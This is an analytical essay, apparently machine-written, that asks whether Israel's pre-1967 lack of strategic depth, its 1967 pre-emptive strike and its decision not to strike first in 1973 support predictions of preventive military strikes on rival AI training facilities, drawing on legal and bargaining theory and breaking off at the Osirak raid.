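# Strategic depth and preventive strikes on rival AI training facilities: how far Israel's doctrine is a guide

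## What strategic depth, pre-emption and prevention mean, and what an AI training facility is

Strategic depth is the space, time and reserves that let a state survive a first attack, recover and keep fighting. A state with little of it may decide to attack before its enemies do. The standard example is Israel before 1967. The country was narrow, its army consisted mostly of reservists with civilian jobs, and its planners doubted that it could survive a war that began with an Arab attack. Some people who write about AI think that the United States or China could end up in a similar position. If one came close to building an AI system far stronger than any its rival had, the rival might decide that waiting was too dangerous and attack the data centres used to train such systems. The question is how far the Israeli case supports that prediction.

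Two events in 2026 made the question less hypothetical. In early March, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). These were probably the first air strikes to target data centres deliberately, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. In August, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the US government in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The options he raised go as far as military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

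### Strategic depth

Space is the most familiar part of strategic depth. A large country can give up land it can spare while the invader's supply lines get longer. Time is the interval between the first attack and defeat, which the defender uses to call up soldiers, move factories and bring in allies. Reserves are the trained people, weapons, fuel and industry that survive the first attack. More of one can partly make up for less of another. A country with a lot of land can gain time by retreating, and a country that keeps large forces always ready needs less time.

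Russia is the usual example of a state with strategic depth. Napoleon reached Moscow in 1812 but still lost most of his army. In 1941 German forces destroyed much of the Soviet air force within days and captured or killed millions of soldiers. By the end of the year they were close to Moscow, roughly 1,000 kilometres from their starting point. Meanwhile, the Soviet government had moved factories east and raised new armies, and it counter-attacked that December. The Soviet Union went on to win the war, though few states have ever suffered a worse first blow. Israel before 1967, by contrast, was about 15 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, between the West Bank and the sea, so an armoured column could in principle have cut the country in two within hours.

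A state can also gain depth without more land by dispersing its aircraft, hardening its bases, or building a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Neither the United States nor China is short of land, so if either lacks depth against a rival's AI, it must lack it in some other sense.

### Pre-emption and prevention

A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. A preventive strike is made when no attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates the two by motive: a pre-emptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive one wants to fight sooner rather than later.

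Israel supplies an example of each. In June 1967 its air force destroyed most of Egypt's warplanes on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, and RAND treats this as the archetype of pre-emption. In 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was not yet running. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would be able to launch a nuclear attack some years later, but no such attack was imminent, which makes the raid a classic preventive strike.

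Pre-emption and prevention require a government to know different things. A government considering pre-emption can count the enemy's forces, since they already exist. Its hard problem is judging intention, because an army that is bluffing can look a lot like one that is about to invade. A government considering prevention has to forecast the rival's future capabilities, and it usually judges the rival's intentions from general beliefs about that kind of regime or power. It may not even think that the rival will attack, only that the chance is too high to live with. RAND gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who expected that within a few years industrialisation would make Russia too strong to defeat. They overestimated Russia's growth, but the belief still helped push them into war.

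Forecasting a rival's AI looks harder than forecasting Russian industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts can at least count planes and missiles, whereas measures of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments looking at the same system could disagree widely about how it changed the balance of power.

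Pre-emption and prevention also differ in timing. Leaders who expect an attack tomorrow have hours to decide, while those who fear one in ten years can normally wait and strike later if things get worse. The exception is when the danger is distant but the chance to prevent it will soon be gone. RAND counts Osirak as such a case, since Israeli leaders thought they had to act at once or lose the opportunity, and it warns that these cases are hard to classify as either pre-emption or prevention. A strike on an AI training facility would probably be another, because the rival would not be about to attack but the attacker would believe it had only months or weeks to act.

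The difference also matters in law. The UN Charter bans states from using force against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list the exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, the authority of the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Some lawyers read the Charter more strictly and would allow self-defence only once an attack occurs. The classic wording of imminence goes back to 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying supplies to rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, then required Britain to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation" (Kurtulus, 2007, *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”*).

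Training a powerful AI model falls far short of this. The Lieber Institute article concludes that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not lawfully use force against it in self-defence. If a government had good evidence that its rival meant to use a new system in an attack within days, a strike would be pre-emptive and much easier to justify legally. Without such evidence, bombing a training facility in peacetime is preventive and usually unlawful. RAND notes that this legal difference makes preventive war much more damaging politically, which gives governments a reason to describe their preventive strikes as something else.

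Governments have done exactly that, and writers on both subjects have followed them. The Israeli government described its 1967 attack as an answer to an assault that threatened the country's existence, and Kurtulus argues that the word "pre-emptive" spread from there, until people used it for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for a possible attack on Iran's nuclear facilities. Kurtulus also doubts that it fits 1967. He works out three conditions for a pre-emptive war:

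- an acute crisis, with the armed forces of both states on high alert;
- offensive weapons on both sides that an attack could destroy;
- rough parity between the two sides in offensive strength.

He finds that the circumstances of June 1967 did not meet all of them. So the best-known example of pre-emption is disputed, though RAND accepts it and calls it arguably the only unambiguous case in a century.

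Writing on AI uses "pre-emption" even more loosely. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the right of self-defence and says that it may require "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people). A commentary from CNAS (2025) uses "military preemption" for a policy of making sure that nobody can build AGI. Both phrases describe prevention. The draft treaty may well rest on the view that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify force at an early stage, but that is an argument for changing the rule on imminence, and the word "pre-emptive" implies that the existing rule already covers the case. A strike on a training facility would fail the first of Kurtulus's conditions unless the two states were already in a military crisis.

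### What a training facility does

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the power and buildings those chips need. Developers currently need a great deal of compute to make AI more capable, as CNAS (2025) explains in a report on global compute. A training facility is a data centre, or a linked group of data centres, where a developer trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

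The largest of these sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips that do simple arithmetic in parallel, linked by a fast network so they can all work on one job. They draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nearly all of it becomes heat, so each site needs a cooling plant large enough to remove it. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands in the open, and Kahn notes that losing cooling units, generators or gas turbines can disable a site without a direct hit on the server halls. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

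A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In a training run, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The software measures how wrong the prediction was, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The chips repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months, and by the end the weights encode what the model has learned. In a later stage, the model is trained on tasks such as programming, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way so that they lose only a little work if something breaks down.

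Training produces a file containing the model's weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for training.

After the training run, the developer uses the chips to run the finished model for customers or the government. It also uses them for research, which includes testing new methods on small models, producing training data, and running AI agents that write code for the next model. This last use worries strategists most. Rendall and colleagues describe it as arguably the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones, so that superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

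A strike on a training facility might therefore interrupt an unfinished training run, reduce the rival's capacity to use a model it already had, or slow its research. It would not affect weights that the developer had already copied elsewhere.

### The argument in four premises

The case for carrying Israel's reasoning over to AI comes down to this:

1. A state that cannot absorb a first blow tends to strike first.
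2. A state that is behind in AI could not absorb its rival's success.
3. It would have little warning of that success.
4. A strike on the rival's training facilities would remove the threat.

If all four premises hold, a state that is falling behind has a strong motive to attack, and strikes on training facilities become more likely. But the link between the first two premises is weak. Premise 1 is about absorbing an attack, while premise 2 is about absorbing a rival's achievement, which does no harm until the rival uses it. Moving from the first premise to the second also means moving from pre-emption to prevention, and evidence about pre-emption does not automatically apply to prevention.

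People who expect strikes on AI facilities, or want governments to prepare for them, generally rely on the historical record for premise 1 and argue mainly for premises 2 and 4. Their critics dispute all four premises, though different critics focus on different ones.

The objection to premise 1 is that there is little historical evidence, because pre-emptive wars are very rare. According to RAND, Israel itself chose not to strike Egypt first in October 1973 because its leaders judged that the political damage would be too great.

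Premise 2 draws the most disagreement. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear behind it, that superintelligence could arrive quickly and let one state find and destroy the other's nuclear forces or block its missiles. They also report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. CNAS argues that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance, since the state would still have to convert it into wealth and military power. A separate RAND proposal, "AGI Rideout", holds that a government can build the ability to withstand a rival's AI, through resilience and new defences. But even a mistaken fear may be enough to start a war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) therefore proposes ways to convince adversaries that the United States would not trample them if it gained a decisive advantage, because their beliefs will determine whether they attack.

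Under premise 3, the argument works only if a state has enough warning to strike but too little for any response except force. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. If so, a state might get no usable warning and be unable to strike in time. With years of warning, it could negotiate, catch up or strengthen its defences, and would have less reason to hurry.

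People disagree about premise 4 because they disagree about what a strike would achieve. Supporters point out that training facilities are large, fixed and easy to damage. Critics reply that the model's weights may be stored elsewhere, that the rival can rebuild, and that a nuclear-armed state might retaliate. Even if the critics are right, a government could still strike, because it acts on its own estimate of what an attack will do, and that estimate can be as wrong as Germany's estimate of Russia was in 1914.

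## Why a state without depth strikes first: Israel's doctrine up to 1967

Israel between 1949 and 1967 is the best support for premise 1, that a state which cannot absorb a first blow tends to strike first. Israeli planners thought the country could lose a war in the first few days, and that a single defeat would end the state. They therefore built a doctrine of early attack, and they acted on it in June 1967.

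### A narrow country with a part-time army

The armistice lines that ended the 1948 war left Israel narrow at its centre. *The Evolution of Israel's National Security Policy* (Risin, 1990) puts greater Tel Aviv 17 kilometres from the Jordanian line, which cut Jerusalem in two. *The Security Imperative* (LaFreniere, 2001) gives a jet's flight time to Tel Aviv as 12 minutes from El Arish, Egypt's forward air base in Sinai, and three to five minutes from Syria or Jordan.

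Israel also had a long land border for its size. Risin counts 13 square kilometres of country for every kilometre of land border, compared with 60 for West Germany and 178 for France. Most of its people and factories were close to that border, on the coastal plain between the West Bank and the sea. Diker (2026), in *Defensible Borders for Israel*, puts 70 percent of the population and 80 percent of industrial capacity there. These figures are not for 1967, but Ben-Horin and Posen (1981), in *Israel's Strategic Doctrine*, describe the same concentration for the earlier period.

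The Israelis had more time to react in the south, where an Egyptian army had to cross the Sinai desert before it could threaten Israel. *Israeli Operational Art* (Obadal, 2012) puts that time at days or even weeks. The desert therefore gave Israel some depth against its strongest enemy, but it belonged to Egypt, and the depth lasted only as long as the Egyptian army stayed on the far side.

Amidror, a retired Israeli major general, explains in *Israel's Requirement for Defensible Borders* why a narrow country is so hard to defend. He assumes that any defensive line will break somewhere, so the defender needs room to place forces one behind another, a reserve strong enough to counter-attack, and enough distance from the cities that the enemy does not reach them first. NATO planners in the Cold War counted on more than 200 kilometres of depth, the whole width of West Germany up to the Rhine.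 Amidror thinks Israel's pre-1967 lines failed to meet all three requirements. He adds that France and Kuwait each came back as states after losing their whole territory to an invader, but that Israel could not expect to recover from such a loss.

Amidror and Diker both want Israel to keep land it took in 1967, so they have a reason to portray the old borders as indefensible. But the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had less at stake, reached a similar conclusion. In a memorandum of 29 June 1967, which Amidror quotes, they advised that on strictly military grounds Israel would need to keep some of the captured land to have defensible borders.

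Israel's army also depended on reservists, who made up almost 80 percent of it in 1967, according to Obadal. Egypt and Syria kept large standing armies, which could attack from their peacetime positions while Israeli reservists were still travelling to their units. Israel's small regular force would have to hold the line until the reservists arrived, with very little ground to give up.

Calling up the reserves early solved that problem but created another, because the economy could not run for long without them. Steinberg describes in *The Evolution of Israeli Military Strategy* how the mobilisation of May 1967 paralysed the economy. Ben-Horin and Posen point out that an Arab government could exploit this by moving troops to the border simply to force Israel into an expensive call-up. Israel was therefore short of time as well as land. It might lose the war in the opening days if it kept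 its reserves at home while an enemy massed, but once it mobilised, it had perhaps a few weeks before it had to fight or send the men home.

### From geography to doctrine

The Israeli government never published a formal strategic doctrine, so Ben-Horin and Posen pieced one together from officers' writings, the army's structure and the way Israel had fought. They found that early planners, given Israel's geography, wanted to create artificial depth by fortifying settlements near the border and, more importantly, to move every war onto enemy territory as quickly as possible. The slogan for this was "defensive strategy, executed offensively", meaning that Israel would fight for its survival by invading.

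Israeli planners rejected the alternative to striking first, which was to absorb an attack and then counter-attack, as the Soviet Union had done in 1941. They did so partly because Israel had no land to give up and partly, as LaFreniere points out, for a diplomatic reason. If outside powers imposed a ceasefire in the first days of a war, before the counter-attack had made progress, Israel could permanently lose the land the attacker had taken, a loss that a larger country might tolerate.

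Diplomacy also explains why Israel stressed speed. According to Ben-Horin and Posen, Israel believed that once it was clearly winning, it had limited time before the superpowers intervened. In 1967 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told his commanders to expect no more than 72 hours before the pressure to stop became severe. Speed also kept casualties down in a country with a small population and let reservists go back to work.

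The same haste shaped the order in which Israel planned to fight its enemies. Israel could not attack on three fronts at once, but it was small enough to move troops quickly between them, so it planned to beat the most dangerous enemy first and defend elsewhere. Dayan told the general facing Jordan to "bite your lip and hold the line" if he came under attack, until the army had finished in Sinai.

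Planners also wanted each war to end in an unmistakable Arab defeat, though they did not think this would settle the conflict. In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, explained that Israel could never assume it had fought the last battle, whereas its neighbours could hope to win a last battle and be rid of the problem. The most Israel could do was win so clearly each time that its enemies eventually gave up. A draw was not enough, because the Arab states could withstand more draws than Israel could.

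An army with these aims gains by shooting first because it can choose where the fighting starts. It can also catch enemy aircraft on the ground and disrupt troops who are still assembling, which partly cancels the enemy's advantage in numbers. Striking first also forces the enemy to improvise, and Israeli officers believed they were much better at improvising than their opponents. Before the 1967 war, Yigal Allon, a commander in 1948 and later foreign minister, argued for such a strike, which he called an "anticipatory counter-offensive". He meant only pre-emption, and opposed preventive war on moral and political grounds.

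In an article that Diker quotes in *A Return to Defensible Borders*, Allon later wrote that a single successful first strike by the Arab armies could cut Israel in more than one place along the old borders. Abba Eban, who was foreign minister in 1967 and much more dovish, eventually defined defensible borders as those "which can be defended without a preemptive initiative". That definition more or less contains premise 1, since it implies that a state has to strike first unless its borders are good enough to let it wait.

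Amidror accepts the reasoning but doubts that a country can rely on striking first. A first strike can substitute for depth only if politicians order it in time. He sees no guarantee that they will, and thinks there is no chance of it if the threat comes from a state with which Israel has signed a peace treaty. This is a serious objection to pre-emption as a policy. It also weakens premise 1 as a prediction, because a government may refuse to strike first even when it has every military reason to do so.

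### Announced triggers

A state with depth can wait until enemy troops cross its border before it decides that a war has begun. Israeli planners thought that would be too late for them, so they needed some earlier event to act on. They called such an event a casus belli, an act that would justify going to war even though nobody had yet attacked. LaFreniere lists four that Israel settled on:

- a unified Arab military command;
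- a large build-up of forces on or near Israel's borders;
- a threat to its economy, trade or resources;
- attacks on its citizens from across the border.

Israel officially declared that it would treat interference with shipping through the Straits of Tiran as grounds for war. The straits are the narrow outlet from the port of Eilat to the Red Sea, and Egyptian guns could close them. Israeli leaders also spoke or wrote about other triggers for war, such as an Egyptian or Syrian takeover of Jordan, or a concentration of Jordanian tanks on the West Bank.

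Ben-Horin and Posen see three uses for announcing triggers in advance. Opponents learn where the limits are and are less likely to start a war by accident. The Israeli government gets a clear signal that deterrence has failed. And if Israel does attack, it has a justification that other countries have already heard. In effect, the triggers moved Israel's line of defence away from the coastal plain without requiring it to hold more land.

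The drawback was that Israel might go to war over something ambiguous, such as a build-up by a neighbour that itself feared an attack. In *Just and Unjust Wars* the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that nobody can list the acts that justify a first strike, because what an act means depends on its context. Israeli governments seem to have partly agreed, since they never treated the triggers as automatic. But a government that ignores its own announced trigger loses whatever the trigger was protecting, and its enemies stop believing in the other triggers. So announcing the triggers may have made some wars less likely and others harder to avoid.

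### May and June 1967

The crisis began on 13 May 1967, when the Soviet government falsely told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Israeli troops were about to attack Syria. According to Fanack's *The June War of 1967*, nobody has ever fully understood why it did so. On 16 May Nasser began to move troops in Sinai, saying he wanted to deter an attack on Syria. New Politics' *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War* notes that Israel had in fact been threatening one.

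Nasser then asked the United Nations to remove the peacekeepers who had stood between Egypt and Israel in Sinai since the Suez war of 1956. New Politics dates the request to 18 May and Fanack to 19 May. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed at once. Israel called up its reserves, and its economy began to decline.

On 23 May Nasser publicly announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel could have survived the loss of Eilat because it had other ports on the Mediterranean, though Eilat was important for its oil imports. But the closure was the clearest of the acts that Israel would treat as grounds for war.

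By its doctrine alone, Israel should have attacked within days, but it waited almost two weeks, mainly because of the United States. In 1957 the American government had promised to keep the straits open in return for an Israeli withdrawal from Sinai, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol sent Eban abroad to find out whether it would keep that promise. President Lyndon Johnson warned that if Israel chose to fight, it would fight alone. Eshkol wanted at least tacit American consent before attacking, since he expected to need American help even if Israel won.

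Meanwhile Israel's military position got worse. By the end of May the Egyptian army had finished crossing Sinai, with seven divisions and about 900 tanks near the border, so Israel had lost the depth that the desert provided. Jordan joined Egypt and Syria in a military alliance, and Iraq began to send forces. All four of LaFreniere's triggers were arguably now present. The Israeli general staff reportedly estimated that each further day of Arab mobilisation would add 200 casualties if war came. Steinberg reports that officials were preparing for as many as 30,000 casualties.

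In September 1967 Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, argued that Israel's waiting had led Egypt to send its reserve formations into Sinai. Because Israel had not responded to the closure of the straits, he said, it looked unable to act without a great power behind it. Rabin had just won a war by attacking, so he had an interest in saying this. But his argument fits the worry about ignored triggers, and it implies that a state without depth loses credibility as well as military position when it waits.

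At the start of June Eshkol formed a unity government and, under public pressure, gave the defence ministry to Dayan. Dayan and Rabin reminded the cabinet that the country had no strategic depth and could not keep its reserves mobilised for long. On the night of 3 June the generals presented their plans and promised success on all three fronts. Johnson had by then given what Obadal calls an unofficial and predictably vague endorsement, and the cabinet approved the attack.

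The air strike began at 07:45 on 5 June. Israeli planners had prepared it for years, and their engineers had designed a rocket-boosted bomb that penetrated deep into a runway before exploding. Egyptian aircraft could not take off from the cratered runways, so Israeli pilots could return and destroy them on the ground. Some pilots flew as many as eight missions that day, which helped convince Nasser that American or British planes had taken part. Within about 90 minutes, Egypt had lost most of its long-range bombers and most of its MiG-21s, its best fighters.

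Historians usually count about 300 Egyptian aircraft destroyed on that first day, between two-thirds and nine-tenths of Egypt's combat planes, depending on how many they think could fly. Israel hit the Jordanian and Syrian air forces that afternoon. Israeli ground troops crossed Sinai and encircled the Egyptian army within 72 hours. The war lasted six days, and fewer than a thousand Israelis died.

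Historians still argue about whether fear or opportunity drove Israel's decision to strike first in 1967, but the first morning of the war showed how much depended on who moved first. Egypt had about 80 bombers within easy reach of Israel's cities, and most of them never took off.

### The general theory

Political scientists who study when vulnerability of this kind leads to war usually start from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to protect itself usually make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argues that its severity depends on whether it is easier to attack than to defend, and whether other governments can tell an army built for defence from one built for attack. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the two kinds of army look alike. Even governments that only want to keep what they have will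 then tend to arm heavily and, in a crisis, hurry to strike.

Geography affects the first of these, because oceans, mountains and buffer zones slow an attacker and so favour the defender. Jervis also stresses how much a government would lose by wrongly trusting a rival. A state that could survive that mistake can risk waiting for better evidence, but Israel's leaders did not think they could take that risk.

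Israel before 1967 looks close to Jervis's worst case. It had defensive aims but an army built for invasion, so its neighbours had little reason to find its intentions reassuring. Nasser described his move into Sinai as deterrence, but it put 900 tanks near the Israeli border.

Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) extends the argument. He argues that when conquest is easy, governments seize territory to make themselves safer, resist each other's gains more fiercely, negotiate less, and keep their plans secret. The rewards of moving first also grow, because a modest early advantage can decide the war. But Van Evera thinks conquest has seldom been easy in modern times, though leaders have often believed it was. This both weakens and supports premise 1, since few states may be as exposed as Israel felt in 1967, but a state that wrongly believes it is exposed may still attack.

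In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon states exactly how large the advantage of moving first has to be, which neither Jervis nor Van Evera does. He starts from the premise that war is costly, so there should normally be some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting. He then asks what could rule out every such deal.

Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Let p1 be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p2 its chance if B strikes first. War does harm worth a to A and b to B, measured on the same scale, and c = a + b. Suppose also that a peace deal gives A the share x.

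- A will keep the deal only if x is at least p1 − a, which is what it could expect from a surprise attack.
- B will keep the deal only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least (1 − p2) − b. This means that x can be at most p2 + b.

Both conditions can hold only if p1 − a is no more than p2 + b, which means p1 − p2 is no more than c. The difference p1 − p2 is the first-strike advantage, or how much better a state's prospects are if it attacks first than if its rival does. When this advantage is larger than the combined costs of war, no peaceful deal is stable, because at least one side would do better by breaking it with a surprise attack. Both governments may understand this and still be unable to make a stable deal, since neither can credibly promise not to attack.

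The numbers below are only illustrative. They compare a shallow state with a deep one, and in each case the state and its rival share the costs of war equally.

| | Shallow state | Deep state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning if it strikes first (p1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of winning if its rival strikes first (p2) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| First-strike advantage (p1 − p2) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Combined costs of war (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
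| Smallest share it would accept | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Largest share its rival would leave it | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The deep state and its rival can settle on any share between 0.45 and 0.65. The shallow state would need at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and its rival would attack rather than leave it more than 0.55, so no share is acceptable to both. If the combined costs of war rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the shallow state and its rival would also have a range of stable deals.

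Weakness alone does not lead a state to strike first. A state with a 0.3 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.25 chance if its rival does is in a terrible position, but it gains almost nothing by going first. Israel had a large first-strike advantage because its own territory was exposed and it had a very good way of attacking an enemy whose aircraft stood in the open. Premise 1 should therefore say that a state tends to strike first if it cannot absorb a first blow and can deliver an effective one.

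Second, the advantage of striking first is the same size for both sides. B's chance of winning is 1 − p2 if it strikes first and 1 − p1 if it does not, a difference of p1 − p2 again. The exposed state's rival therefore has just as much reason to strike first. Both governments can work this out, so each has to worry that the other will strike early because it expects to be attacked.

Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often shrink the range of possible deals than rule out every deal. A smaller range makes it easier for some other problem, such as a misjudgement of the rival's strength, to cause war. He treats shifts in power over time separately, with a different condition.

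His model also helps explain why Israel waited two weeks. Attacking would have meant losing American support, and as long as Eshkol thought that loss would be serious, waiting could be the better choice even with the straits closed. Israel's borders did not change between 23 May and 5 June, but by early June the expected American reaction had softened and the call-up was making peace more expensive by the day.

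## Whether Israel's record supports the link between shallow borders and striking first

The 1967 war supports premise 1 only if Israel could not have absorbed an Egyptian first strike and its leaders attacked because they expected one. Historians dispute both claims. Israel also kept striking first after 1967, when its borders were much easier to defend, so the rest of its record matters too.

### The dispute over 1967

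Israeli intelligence did not foresee the crisis. Siman-Tov and Even write in *The Six Day War* (2018) that the army's Intelligence Directorate had expected no war before 1970, partly because Egypt was busy fighting in Yemen. When Egyptian troops entered Sinai in mid-May, its analysts thought the move was for defence and deterrence. They changed their minds on 19 May, once the UN peacekeepers had gone. On 28 May its head, Aharon Yariv, told the general staff that he had failed, and that Nasser was now willing to attack. The cabinet's decision of 4 June referred to preventing an "imminent attack".

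However, the directorate had also made a case for war that did not depend on an imminent attack. In a survey dated 31 May, its analysts expected that if Israel waited another two or three weeks, Egypt would bring in troops from Yemen and new Soviet equipment. They also expected the Egyptian air force to get better at attacking and at surviving an attack, so that each day of waiting reduced Israel's chance of controlling the air. This is an argument for preventive war, though on a timescale of weeks instead of years. Siman-Tov and Even read the survey as a recommendation to strike first, and Yariv presented it to ministers on 2 June.

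American analysts thought Israel was in much less danger. *Getting it Right* (Robarge, 2005) describes a CIA memorandum of 23 May which concluded that Israel could defend itself against simultaneous attacks on every front. Two days later Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sent Washington an estimate that the Arab armies badly outgunned Israel. CIA analysts rejected it in five hours as a probable gambit to obtain weapons, public commitments and approval for Israeli military action. Johnson told Eban that if Egypt attacked, "you will whip hell out of them".

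The CIA did forecast the war well, although Robarge is the agency's chief historian and is celebrating one of its successes. But the war tested only half of the forecast, because Israel attacked first and never had to cope with being attacked first itself.

If the CIA was right, Israel could have absorbed a first blow, though more people would have died. The Israeli government quickly dismissed that option. According to RAND, waiting to be hit would have protected Israel from political blame and given the Soviet Union no pretext to intervene, but Israel would have had to fight the opening battles on Egypt's terms. One minister asked whether anybody really thought Israel should let the enemy strike first just to prove who had started the war.

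Kurtulus finds that two of his three conditions for a pre-emptive war were missing. He accepts that the two sides were roughly equal in strength, but argues that the crisis had eased by the end of May. Egyptian deployments had largely stopped, an Egyptian vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June, and both superpowers were holding back their allies. He also argues that only Egypt's aircraft were vulnerable, because they stood in the open, while Israel had begun building concrete shelters for its fighters after the 1956 war.

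Kurtulus's account has some weaknesses. Part of the calm was an Israeli deception, since Dayan told reporters two days before the attack that diplomacy must have its chance. And if only one side's aircraft are exposed, the other side still has a strong reason to strike. But that reason is more opportunity than fear, so his finding still counts against the view that Israel's vulnerability forced it into war in 1967.

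He also doubts that Israel's narrow waist affected its war plans much. Arab artillery could reach all but one of Israel's air bases, yet only one of the three Israeli operations on the Jordanian front aimed to push those guns back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Israel had planned to beat Egypt first and only hold the line against Jordan.

Israeli leaders' later statements are mixed evidence. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the 1967 war and later became prime minister, said in August 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations did "not prove that Nasser was really about to attack us", and added, "We decided to attack him." New Politics quotes these lines as evidence that Israel did not expect an attack. But in the next sentence, included in *Excerpts from Begin Speech* (2018), Begin called the war self-defence "in the noblest sense of the term". He was defending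 that summer's invasion of Lebanon as a justified war of choice, so it suited him to describe 1967 the same way.

Rabin told *Le Monde* in February 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war, since the two divisions he first sent into Sinai were too few for an offensive. But by the end of May there were seven. Rabin says in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Chief of Staff, Yitzhak Rabin's Testimony* that two more weeks of waiting would have broken Israel, because the Arab states had more stamina. These statements are compatible, since Nasser may have had no plan for war and Israel may still have been unable to risk waiting to see what he did next.

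Oren makes roughly this defence in *Did Israel Want the Six Day War?*, drawing on Israeli government papers. The army put the cost of waiting at twenty million dollars a day. Workers dug mass graves in a Tel Aviv park, and hospitals prepared 14,000 beds. At a meeting on 3 June, Dayan shouted that it was lunacy to wait. Oren also writes that Egypt had planned to attack southern Israel on 27 May, and that Nasser called it off after a visit from the Soviet ambassador. Kurtulus finds the evidence for this plan unconvincing. Even if Oren is right, the cancelled plan does not show that an attack was imminent when Israel struck nine days later, although it would have given Israel good reason to fear another one.

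Karsh (2017), in *The Six Day War*, goes further and argues that another war was inevitable because the Arab states rejected the existence of a Jewish state. This is again an argument for prevention, because if Israeli leaders believed this, they had good reason to fight while conditions favoured them, whatever Nasser intended that week.

1967 gives premise 1 some support, though less than its reputation suggests. The evidence that Egypt was about to attack is thin. There is much better evidence that Israeli leaders thought waiting would increase Israel's losses, and that they could not keep their reservists mobilised for long, so the strategic depth they were running out of was mainly time.

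### October 1973

By 1973 Israel had the depth it had lacked before the 1967 war. Sinai put roughly 200 kilometres of desert between the Egyptian army and the old border, and the Golan Heights gave northern Israel a buffer of about 20 kilometres against Syria. The 1967 victory had also made people complacent. A CIA review (2012) of why American analysts missed the 1973 attack lists, as one reason, the belief that the Arab states now knew they were too weak to fight.

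Around midnight on 5 October, a trusted Egyptian source told Israel that Egypt and Syria would attack before dark the next day. The warning was correct, and governments rarely get a clearer case for pre-emption.

The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to mobilise about 200,000 troops and to bomb Syrian missile sites and airfields that afternoon. Dayan, still defence minister, opposed the strike and wanted to call up only about 50,000. He feared that a full mobilisation would let the Arab states claim they were acting in self-defence. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved mobilising 100,000 to 120,000 troops but rejected the strike. "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody," she said. The Americans were not convinced that an attack was coming, and a successful Israeli strike would have destroyed the only proof of it.

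The Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal and dug in on the east bank, while Syrian forces retook part of the Golan. Israel recovered and drove into both countries before the fighting ended. About 2,600 Israelis died, roughly three times as many as in 1967. RAND still thinks Meir's decision not to strike first made sense, given the American reaction she feared, the limited aims of the Arab states and Israel's buffer of land. RAND is also unsure whether a strike on the morning of the attack would have changed the course of the war.

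Israel's decision not to strike first in 1973 looks like good evidence for the link between shallow borders and striking first, since Israel had gained depth by then. But American pressure also favoured waiting, and the ministers talked mostly about that. Depth probably made it safe enough to heed the American objection. If the same warning had come with Egyptian divisions on the pre-1967 border, Meir might well have chosen differently. The strike Elazar proposed was against Syria, where Israel had much less room to retreat, which perhaps also supports the link.

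### Osirak and al-Kibar

The next times Israel struck first, its targets were nuclear programmes. Iraq's Osirak reactor was more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Israel had years of warning. In 1979 Israeli intelligence estimated that Iraq would have all the equipment it needed by 1982 and could test a crude bomb by 1985. Israel tried to persuade France and Italy to stop supplying Iraq, and its agents tried to obstruct the programme, but neither effort achieved much.

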